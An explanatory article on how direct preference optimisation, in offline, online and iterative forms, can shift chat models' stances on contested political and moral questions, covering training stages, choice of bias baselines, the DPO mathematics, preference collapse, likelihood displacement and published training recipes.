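# How direct preference optimisation, offline and online, shifts chat models' judgements on political, religious and moral questions

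## Base models, chat models and judgements on contested questions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another AI system has marked one answer in each pair as better, and the training makes answers like that one more probable. Developers have used DPO and related methods since 2023 to make chat models more helpful, more pleasant to use and safer. If the people or systems choosing between answers tend to favour one side of a dispute over abortion, immigration or religion, the model may come to favour that side too, even if no developer intended it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of a chat model's apparent outlook it explains.

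*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" to illustrate how a model's answers change during training. The two responses here are invented. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, might carry on with "Should we raise the pension age? Should we leave the treaty? Candidates in all four districts answered our questionnaire." A chat model, which has had further training as an assistant, might reply that a complete stop would probably do more harm than good, that immigrants fill jobs employers cannot otherwise fill, and that a well-run system can deal with fair worries about housing.

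The base model in this invented example has not answered the question. On another attempt it might produce an angry letter to a newspaper or a speech in praise of open borders, because its training text contains examples of each. The chat model gives a judgement in a reasonable tone, and would probably give much the same one each time it was asked.

### The usual order of training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, states, "A base model does not answer you." In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush,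 added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Several stages of training separate those two behaviours. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the same institute. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, academic papers, code and other text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this case. It picks up most of its knowledge here, along with whatever mixture of opinions the text contains. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

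The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to imitate them. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a model that has been through SFT answers "Paris". An SFT dataset can teach a stance even if it wasn't built for a political purpose. For example, if most of its answers on immigration are favourable, the model has mostly favourable answers to imitate.

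DPO belongs to the preference training stage, which uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, both answers explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The chosen answer describes how air molecules scatter blue light, and the rejected one mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A reward model is a separate model that learns from many such pairs to score any answer by how likely labellers would be to choose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique, the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. DPO has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

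Each preference label records a choice between two whole answers, so training on these labels can also shift a model's opinions. If two answers concern immigration, and the chosen one is both better written and more favourable to immigrants, the label does not record which quality led to the choice. Training raises the probability of the whole chosen answer relative to the rejected one, including both its style and its political views.

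The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as doing sums or writing code that must pass tests. No program can check whether a country ought to stop immigration, so this stage is the one least obviously able to affect a model's politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, searched Olmo 3's training data for political material but left out this stage because its data is mostly mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning can still affect a model's politics when something other than a checking program determines the reward. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's models for answers that fit written character traits, one of which is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues.

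This order is common but not universal. Lambert traces how it has changed since OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, then trained a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning against it. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs. DeepSeek's R1 put a large run of reinforcement learning before its main round of SFT, and several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. The distinction between base and chat models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later stages. Recent base models have therefore already seen a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's, so some apparent effects of later training may have begun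 during base training.

### What counts as evaluative bias

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree at least partly because their values differ. Bhatia and colleagues contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with "What is the current immigration rate?", which a reference book can settle. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which includes support for carbon taxes but excludes whether the climate is changing. Many real questions involve both facts and values. Economists can study whether immigration lowers wages, for example, but economics alone cannot decide whether lower wages would justify a closed border.

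The position that an answer takes on such a topic is its stance: support, neutral or oppose. The label attaches to the topic and not to the wording of the question, so "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposing immigration. Single answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Bhatia and colleagues therefore work with averages. They write a model's position on a topic T as

v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s = support, neutral, oppose,

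where x is a question on the topic, y is an answer sampled from the model, and p is the probability that a classifier gives to each stance for that answer. The result is three shares that add up to one. A model might come out at 50% support, 40% neutral and 10% oppose on immigration.

Evaluative bias is a systematic tilt in a model's stated judgements on contested questions, measured against a named baseline. In the notation above, it is the difference between the model's v(T) and the baseline's. The term does not imply here, as it does in ordinary use, that the tilt is wrong. Ceron and colleagues write "stance" instead of "bias" because readers tend to take a bias as something that needs correcting.

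Stereotyping is distinct from taking a position on a contested question, although the same model may do both. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) describes stereotypes as overgeneralised or false beliefs about part of the population, usually a social group. A model that makes the thief in its stories an immigrant has a stereotyped association, but it may still argue for generous immigration policy when asked. People can also favour strict borders without believing anything false about immigrants.

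An answer can also show evaluative bias without any factual error. It can give accurate figures for the taxes that immigrants pay, the companies they found and the hospitals they staff, yet be heavily one-sided because it omits every disadvantage of immigration. The scoring scheme in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias "even when individual facts are correct". A model that misstates the immigration rate has made a mistake but has not shown bias, unless its mistakes keep favouring the same side.

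Refusal and neutrality cause more trouble in practice, because later training changes how often a model takes sides as well as which side it takes. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts, compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from none to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen. This rise can reverse a study's conclusion. Qwen's agreement score, which the benchmark uses as a sign of how consistent a model's stances are, fell from 56.5% to 54.2% after tuning, but with neutral and unsure answers excluded it rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. A study that reports only the share of supportive answers runs the same risk, because that share can fall either when a model switches sides or when it takes sides less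 often.

A neutral answer can still favour one side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model which refuses political requests from only one side is biased overall, even if each refusal looks reasonable. Evasive answers can also favour a side. A model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might state the current share, and some readers will take this as an endorsement. For such reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic score refusals separately from other signs of bias.

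### Choosing a baseline

A model's tilt depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chat model above (50% support, 40% neutral, 10% oppose) began as a base model at 45%, 25% and 30%, and had already reached its current position after SFT. Its opposition to immigration is then two thirds lower than the base model's, but preference training has not changed its average stance. Compared with public opinion, it leans towards immigration in a country where most voters want less of it, and perhaps against it in a country where most want more.

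Which of these baselines is right depends on the question. Comparing a chat model with its base model shows the combined effect of all later training. Comparing it with the SFT model, which is normally the frozen reference in DPO, isolates the effect of preference training. Comparing it with a population's opinions shows whom it resembles, but Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has argued that either the distribution of human opinion or the zero point of a political quiz is neutral.

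A further option, which developers have mostly chosen, is symmetry between sides. Anthropic gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topics from opposing political perspectives and checks whether both requests in a pair receive equally thorough help. Stray and colleagues instead compare how much each side approves of the same answer. They first ask people where they stand on an issue, then how far they approve of an AI answer to a question about it. The most neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂| between the two sides' approval scores, among answers that can't be changed to raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. That last condition rules out an answer that both sides dislike equally, as they might a refusal.

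The two kinds of symmetry can give different results. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness. Stray and colleagues studied 7,434 American participants across 20 issues. The default answers of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, won more approval on average from the liberal side, as did those of the GPT, Gemini and Llama models, but not Grok's. These results don't directly contradict each other, since they come from different models, and even a single model could produce both if it argued either side equally well on request but answered ordinary questions in a way that liberals like better. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias reflects another choice, which is to count all traffic, most of it unrelated to politics.

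The evidence does not support treating a base model as a neutral standard. Ceron and colleagues sampled four collections of pretraining text and found between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later checkpoints in eight policy areas, including migration and social welfare, though more weakly. The weaker lean may partly be due to the test format, since base models often fail to give a usable answer. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers could follow only the Olmo family through its training stages, so it does not prove that the documents caused the stances.

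Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views are a political position like any other, and that declining to take a side tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. This suggests that there is no better baseline for measuring bias. If they are right, and their argument is hard to reject for questions of value, then a claim that a model "is biased" is incomplete without a stated point of comparison.

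The most important comparison for preference training is with the model just before that training. If the SFT model is evenly divided on immigration and the same model leans one way after DPO, preference training has added a tilt. If both lean the same way and the DPO model leans further, it has strengthened an existing tilt. If both give the same spread of stances, it has not changed them. Preference training could also weaken or reverse a tilt, which is what a developer who trains for even-handedness hopes to achieve.

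Much of the published evidence cannot separate these cases because it compares only the base model with the final chat model. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the questions it tested but flipped the direction of the bias score on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting for two sizes of Llama 3.1. Such a flip could come from the SFT examples, from the preference pairs, or from a large shift caused by one and partly reversed by the other. Researchers need the checkpoint between SFT and preference training to find out which.

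## How DPO turns a majority preference into a model's answer

Any tilt that DPO adds is a shift away from the reference model, normally the SFT model. The size of the shift that training aims for can be calculated from the method's mathematics, and when labellers are narrowly split on a question, it can be far larger than the majority's margin.

### Reward, penalty and the ideal model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that developers already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It looks for the model that maximises

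E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reference model is π_ref. The reward r(x, y) is a number that is higher for answers labellers like more, and E is the average over prompts from the dataset and answers sampled from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this case it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the model's own answers, and it equals zero only when the two models are identical. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

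Without the penalty, a model trained to maximise reward would give only one answer to each question. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a case in which 51% of labellers prefer the first of two answers. An accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, so a model that only maximises reward gives it every time.

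With the penalty in place, the problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives line by line. Both terms are averages over the model's answers, so they combine into the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the lower half of the fraction, except that the expression does not add up to one over all possible answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that and changes the objective only by log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal. The ideal model is therefore

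π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The resulting probability of each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A small β magnifies differences in reward. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, however much labellers like it.

### From labellers' choices to a loss

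Nobody can use that formula directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and labellers supply choices, not rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as

p(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference between the rewards counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

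Rafailov and colleagues exploited that last property. Solving the ideal model's formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Z(x) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), is the implicit reward. A developer can compute it directly from the two models' probabilities. Write π_θ for the model in training, with θ for its adjustable parameters, y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one. The gap between their implicit rewards is

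u = β log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ),

and the DPO loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −E[ log σ(u) ].

At the first step π_θ and π_ref are the same, so u is zero for every pair. Training then changes θ a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient:

∇L = −β · E[ σ(−u) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r|x) ) ].

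The bracketed term raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−u) weights each pair. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and approaches 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### A 60:40 split

Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer answer A, which favours immigration, to answer B, which opposes it, and that the model can give only these two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Dividing the ideal model's formula for A by the one for B removes Z(x) and leaves

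π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

The ideal model's odds of giving A are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of A multiply by | A's share if the reference gave it 50% | A's share if the reference gave it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

Starting from an even reference model, the ideal model reproduces the labellers' split at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it gives the answer that 40% of labellers preferred less than 2% of the time, and a 51% majority becomes 60%. In the last column, a 60% majority turns a reference model that opposed immigration nine times in ten into one that favours it more than eight times in ten.

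The gradient explains why training does not stop at 60%. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and training has raised A to 60%. The implicit reward gap between A and B is then β times 0.405, or about 0.04 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that small means labellers prefer A only 51% of the time. In the labels the figure is 60%, so training keeps raising A's probability. The pushes from the 60% of labels that favour A and the 40% that favour B balance only when the implicit reward gap reaches 0.405. At β = 0.1, this takes a change in the model's log-odds ten times as large as the one that brought A to 60%, and A ends up at 98%.

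The same arithmetic applies to groups of answers, so if every favourable answer has a reward 0.405 higher than every opposing one, the table gives the total share of favourable answers, however many wordings there are. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and accuracy, so the reward difference linked to stance could be smaller than 0.405, or larger if the better-written answers mostly take one side.

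### What a real training run adds

The figures in the table are for data that contain the 60:40 split, but a typical preference dataset records one label per pair. If the only label for a prompt favours A, the preference looks unanimous. The loss then keeps falling however large the gap u grows, so β provides no stopping point. The split may still reappear across prompts. Among a thousand similar questions about immigration, labellers might choose the favourable answer 600 times. A model that learns only this pattern should settle near the figures in the table, but one that memorises individual pairs could go well beyond them on those pairs.

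Training also ends after a finite number of steps. Lambert describes DPO as moving towards a fixed solution, which the dataset and β determine in advance, while online reinforcement learning adjusts as it samples new answers. How close a run gets to that solution depends on its length, its step size and β, which multiplies the gradient. In the two-answer example, with the simplest form of gradient descent, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the full shift in log-odds ten times larger and the initial change per step ten times smaller, so completing the same fraction of the shift takes a hundred times as many steps. A short run at β = 0.1 could therefore move a model less than one of the same length at β = 1, the opposite of what the table suggests. The optimisers that most developers use rescale each step according to the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of this effect but not reliably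 all of it, so we can't tell from β alone how far a given model has moved.

### When chosen answers become less likely too

A real model can also give answers other than A and B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured against the reference model, so halving the rejected answer's probability lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen answer's. Suppose both start at 20%. If the chosen answer falls to 10% and the rejected one to 1%, the ratio improves tenfold, but the share of all other answers rises from 60% to 89%, and the loss does not control what those answers are.

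*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone, that the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied cases where the chosen answers' probability drops, which they call likelihood displacement. They gave three small models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, trained each model briefly to give the preferred token, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. At its lowest point in each run, the preferred token's probability had fallen by between 21 and 96 percentage points.

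The lost probability often went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front, but when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, it could go to the opposite answer. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and raised that of "Yes". Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the model's output layer, which stores a vector for each token. DPO pushes the model along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share much of their negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes it, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

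Longer answers behaved in a similar way. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a set of them fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Google's Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

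Ordinary preference data contain many such near-duplicates. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-made labels, whose chosen and rejected answers were both "Female." It also reports that the average probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell on prompts not used in training.

Likelihood displacement could affect political stance. If two answers both favour immigration and differ only in style, DPO might make both less likely and shift probability towards neutral or opposing answers, even though no label favoured those. It could equally shift probability towards other favourable answers and leave the average stance unchanged. Razin and colleagues caution that where the probability goes is generally hard to predict, and their long-answer experiments concerned refusals, where the direction is easy to check. Their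 result still undermines the assumption that if every chosen answer in a dataset leans one way, DPO must push the model that way.

The remedies for likelihood displacement have drawbacks. Razin and colleagues devised a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair are. They add up the internal vectors the model produces for each answer, which gives S_c for the chosen answer and S_r for the rejected one. The score is ⟨S_c, S_r⟩ − ‖S_c‖², the overlap between the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Groups of pairs with higher scores showed larger falls in the chosen answers' probability, whereas counting the differences in wording did not predict the falls. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. This worked when up to 15% of the pairs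 were kept, so the method discards at least 85% of them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer's probability, also prevented the collapse in refusals but raised them less. Yang and colleagues instead shrink the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below one. This makes the chosen answers more probable but narrows the margin between chosen and rejected answers.

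### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a model almost entirely ignores the minority's preference. They show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, and they identify two separate causes. One is a small β, as in the 60:40 example. They calculate that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. By the formula above, a 62% majority is enough when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

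The other cause is a lopsided reference model, which matters even at β = 1. If the reference model gives an answer a 1% share and 60% of labellers prefer it, the ideal model still gives it only about 1.5%. The collapse then preserves the SFT model's view over the labellers'. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a Llama-2-7B reference model and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The finding is therefore weak evidence about stance by itself. One text can be a hundred times more probable than another just because it is shorter, and thousands of other texts may take the same position as the less probable one.

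Whether collapse is a fault depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Sharpening a majority preference is useful when the majority is right. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want the model to preserve the split only where no single answer is correct. Even on those questions, a model that reproduced a six-to-four split on immigration would tell about six people in ten that it should rise and the other four that it should fall, depending on chance. One answer that fairly set out both positions might serve all of them better. Standard DPO can produce such an answer, but only if labellers are shown it and prefer it.

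### Disagreement that the labels hide

A 60:40 split can arise because every labeller finds the answers almost equally good and picks A slightly more often, or because 60% firmly support A and 40% firmly object to it. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both cases the same reward difference of 0.405, so DPO's target would be the same 98% in each.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a labeller's choice but is absent from the training data, such as who the labeller is. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly improves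 the answers for most users but seriously harms the minority who need the money.

If 80% of these customers are well off and choose the answer without the grant, the reward difference between the two answers is ln 4. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, a model trained to the ideal solution would mention the grant in a fifth of its answers at β = 1, but in only about one in a million at β = 0.1. The labels record how many customers preferred each answer, but not how much it mattered to them.

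Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn labeller prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The researchers also prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences, so labellers who want to influence a model have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

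These theorems concern reward models trained on evenly sampled pairs. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model through its implicit reward, so a similar result should apply, although real datasets compare some kinds of answer far more often than others.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to raise β. In the 60:40 example, β = 1 preserves the labellers' split if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. But one value of β normally applies to the whole dataset, so a developer who raises it to protect minority opinions on immigration also limits what the model can learn about clear writing or useful code. A higher β also keeps the model closer to any bias that remains after SFT.

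Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to treating pairwise preferences as if they came from a reward attached to each single answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the DPO loss with

L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ],

where h is the implicit reward gap u divided by β. The squared term has a definite minimum. Even when all the labels for a pair agree, training aims for h = 1/(2β) and no further, which removes the runaway that DPO has with one label per pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an artificial test with a small set of options in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

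In the 60:40 example, starting from an even reference model with β = 0.1, the IPO loss is smallest when A has a 73% share, compared with 98% for DPO. IPO's result is closer to the original split, but the two methods use β on different scales. For narrow majorities, IPO moves the model about a quarter as far in log-odds as DPO at the same β, so IPO with β = 0.025 would also give 98%. IPO's real advantage is with unanimous or single labels. It does not preserve a split or prevent likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed with IPO.

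Soft labels replace the all-or-nothing label with a probability. If ten people judged a pair and six preferred A, the loss can use 0.6 as its target. This needs several labellers for each pair, which multiplies the cost of the data. Conservative DPO, a cheaper version that Lambert lists, assumes that a fixed fraction of labels are wrong and softens every target by the same amount. Both versions give the loss a finite minimum, but neither undoes the effect of a small β. At β = 0.1, a target of 0.6 leads to the same 98%, and assuming that 10% of the labels are wrong lowers the figure only to about 96%. Conservative DPO also treats the minority's preferences as mistakes, which is a poor description of opposition to immigration.

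Xiao and colleagues designed an objective, preference matching, whose ideal solution keeps the split exactly. It removes the reference model from the penalty and maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), where the second term rewards variety. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so a 60:40 preference between two answers stays 60:40. Without the reference model, however, the small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard method.

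Xiao and colleagues' workable version applies the new term only to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it reduced the average mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve minority answers. These experiments used reinforcement learning on general helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version for later work.

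Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement instead of preserving it. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that labellers judged it by different standards. They tested it on a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The researchers then scored each answer by the low end of its range. With this scoring, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13.4% of the time on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

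For contested questions, the same pessimistic scoring would favour answers that no large group of labellers strongly dislikes. This might encourage either evasion or fair summaries of both sides. The scoring also requires a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to remove.

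## Online DPO: ranking the model's own answers during training

Offline DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which developers usually collect before training, often from other models. As training changes the model, its own answers become less like those in the pairs. In online DPO, the model writes new pairs during training and a judge, which can be another language model or a reward model, ranks them. The judge's leanings therefore influence the model throughout training, and whether a slight leaning grows depends largely on how the developer handles the reference model.

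### The procedure

Later recipes build on the version that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, set out:

1. Draw a prompt from a collection.
2. Sample two answers to it from the model in its current state.
3. Have the judge pick the better answer, which becomes the chosen one. The other becomes the rejected one.
4. Take one DPO step on that pair, measured against the reference model.
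5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a different source of pairs:

L_online = −E[ log σ(u) ], with y_c and y_r sampled from π_t,

where π_t is the model at step t and u is the implicit reward gap, as before. A change in the model's parameters also changes which answers it will write next, but the update ignores this and treats each pair as ordinary data.

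Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as judge. They used the SFT model as the reference throughout and set β to 0.1. The judge scored each pair in both orders so that coming first gave an answer no advantage. On a summarising task, human raters preferred online DPO's answers in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 8%, and called the rest ties. On a helpfulness test, the figures were 59% and 20%.

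That comparison changed the source of the labels as well as the training method, because the offline model learned from human labels and the online model from PaLM 2-L's. The quality of the judge clearly mattered. When another AI model, Gemini Pro, compared the summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time if PaLM 2-L had been the training judge, but only 36% if the training judge had been no bigger than the model being trained.

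Guo and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions. Asking it to prefer "helpful and very short" answers cut the model's average answer from about 120 tokens to about 40, with no new labels. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. They suggest that the same method could teach qualities such as impartiality, though they tested only length. If it also works for stance, rewording the judge's prompt could reduce a tilt in the model's answers or, if done carelessly, introduce one.

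### Mistral's recipe for Ministral 3

The French company Mistral uses online DPO in models it releases to the public. It trained its July 2025 audio model with both offline and online DPO, and the online version improved the model's answers more (*Voxtral*, 2025). *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, January 2026) gives a fuller recipe for a family of small open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

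For each prompt, the model being trained writes two answers at a temperature of 0.7. At lower temperatures, sampling picks improbable words less often. A pairwise reward model then takes the conversation and both answers and estimates the probability that each answer is better. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop loses automatically.

Mistral uses those probabilities as soft labels. The paper describes the loss in words. In the notation used here, it would be

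L = −E[ p · log σ(u) + (1 − p) · log σ(−u) ],

where p is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and u is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. The loss is smallest when σ(u) = p. If the judge always gives an answer favouring immigration a 55% chance against one opposing it, that leaning enters the loss as 55:45, whereas hard labels would make it look unanimous.

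Two further adjustments keep training stable. Liu and colleagues also tune the reward model's temperature to calibrate its win probabilities. Doubling that temperature would turn a win probability of 55% into 52.5%, which has the same effect on the ideal solution as doubling β. Calibration matches the reward model's confidence to how often labellers prefer the answer it favours, so it corrects overconfidence but not any leaning the labellers had. The second adjustment, β-rescaling, makes the loss less sensitive to β. The paper gives neither a formula for it nor the value of β. If it works by dividing the loss by β, it cancels the β in front of the gradient, so β still sets the target but has less influence on the speed of training.

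Mistral's instruct models, meant for ordinary chat, go through SFT and then online DPO. Its reasoning models go through SFT on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general tasks. Online DPO is the last stage to shape their answers, which is not the usual order for preference training. Mistral removes the model's reasoning before the judge sees an answer, so only the stance in the final answer can affect the ranking. Online DPO brought large gains on chat benchmarks for the two bigger reasoning models but no significant gain for the smallest.

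### Iterative DPO works in rounds

Iterative DPO refreshes the pairs less often. The developer samples answers to thousands of prompts, has a judge rank them, and trains on the whole batch before sampling again from the new model. The pairs stay fixed within each round, as they do in offline DPO.

Meta trained Llama 3 in this way, with people as the main judges. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each consisting of SFT on the pretrained model followed by DPO at β = 0.1. Annotators compared answers from two different models, and the DPO data came mainly from the latest batches of comparisons, for which the best models from earlier rounds had generated the answers. Meta kept only pairs in which the annotator rated one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other. It also added an SFT term to the loss, partly to keep the probability of chosen answers from falling.

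People can rank answers between rounds of training but could hardly do so at every training step, which is one reason developers train in rounds. Other developers have a model do the ranking instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), each model starts from the previous one and trains on pairs of answers that the previous model both wrote and judged, so the previous model's leanings affect both the answers and their ranking.

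Researchers use the names inconsistently. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online DPO" for a procedure that runs in rounds. Some cases are intermediate. Tülu 3's developers, for example, sampled some answers from their own SFT model, but only once, before DPO began. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that including these answers gave better results than using other models' answers alone.

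### What changes for evaluative bias

An offline dataset contains a limited set of judgements about particular answers, and these become less relevant to the model's behaviour if it stops giving answers like those. An online judge ranks the model's current answers. Suppose a model moves from cautious to warm support for immigration. The online judge will then compare warm answers with warmer ones. If it prefers the warmer ones, the model can keep moving in that direction, while a judge that prefers caution would move it back.

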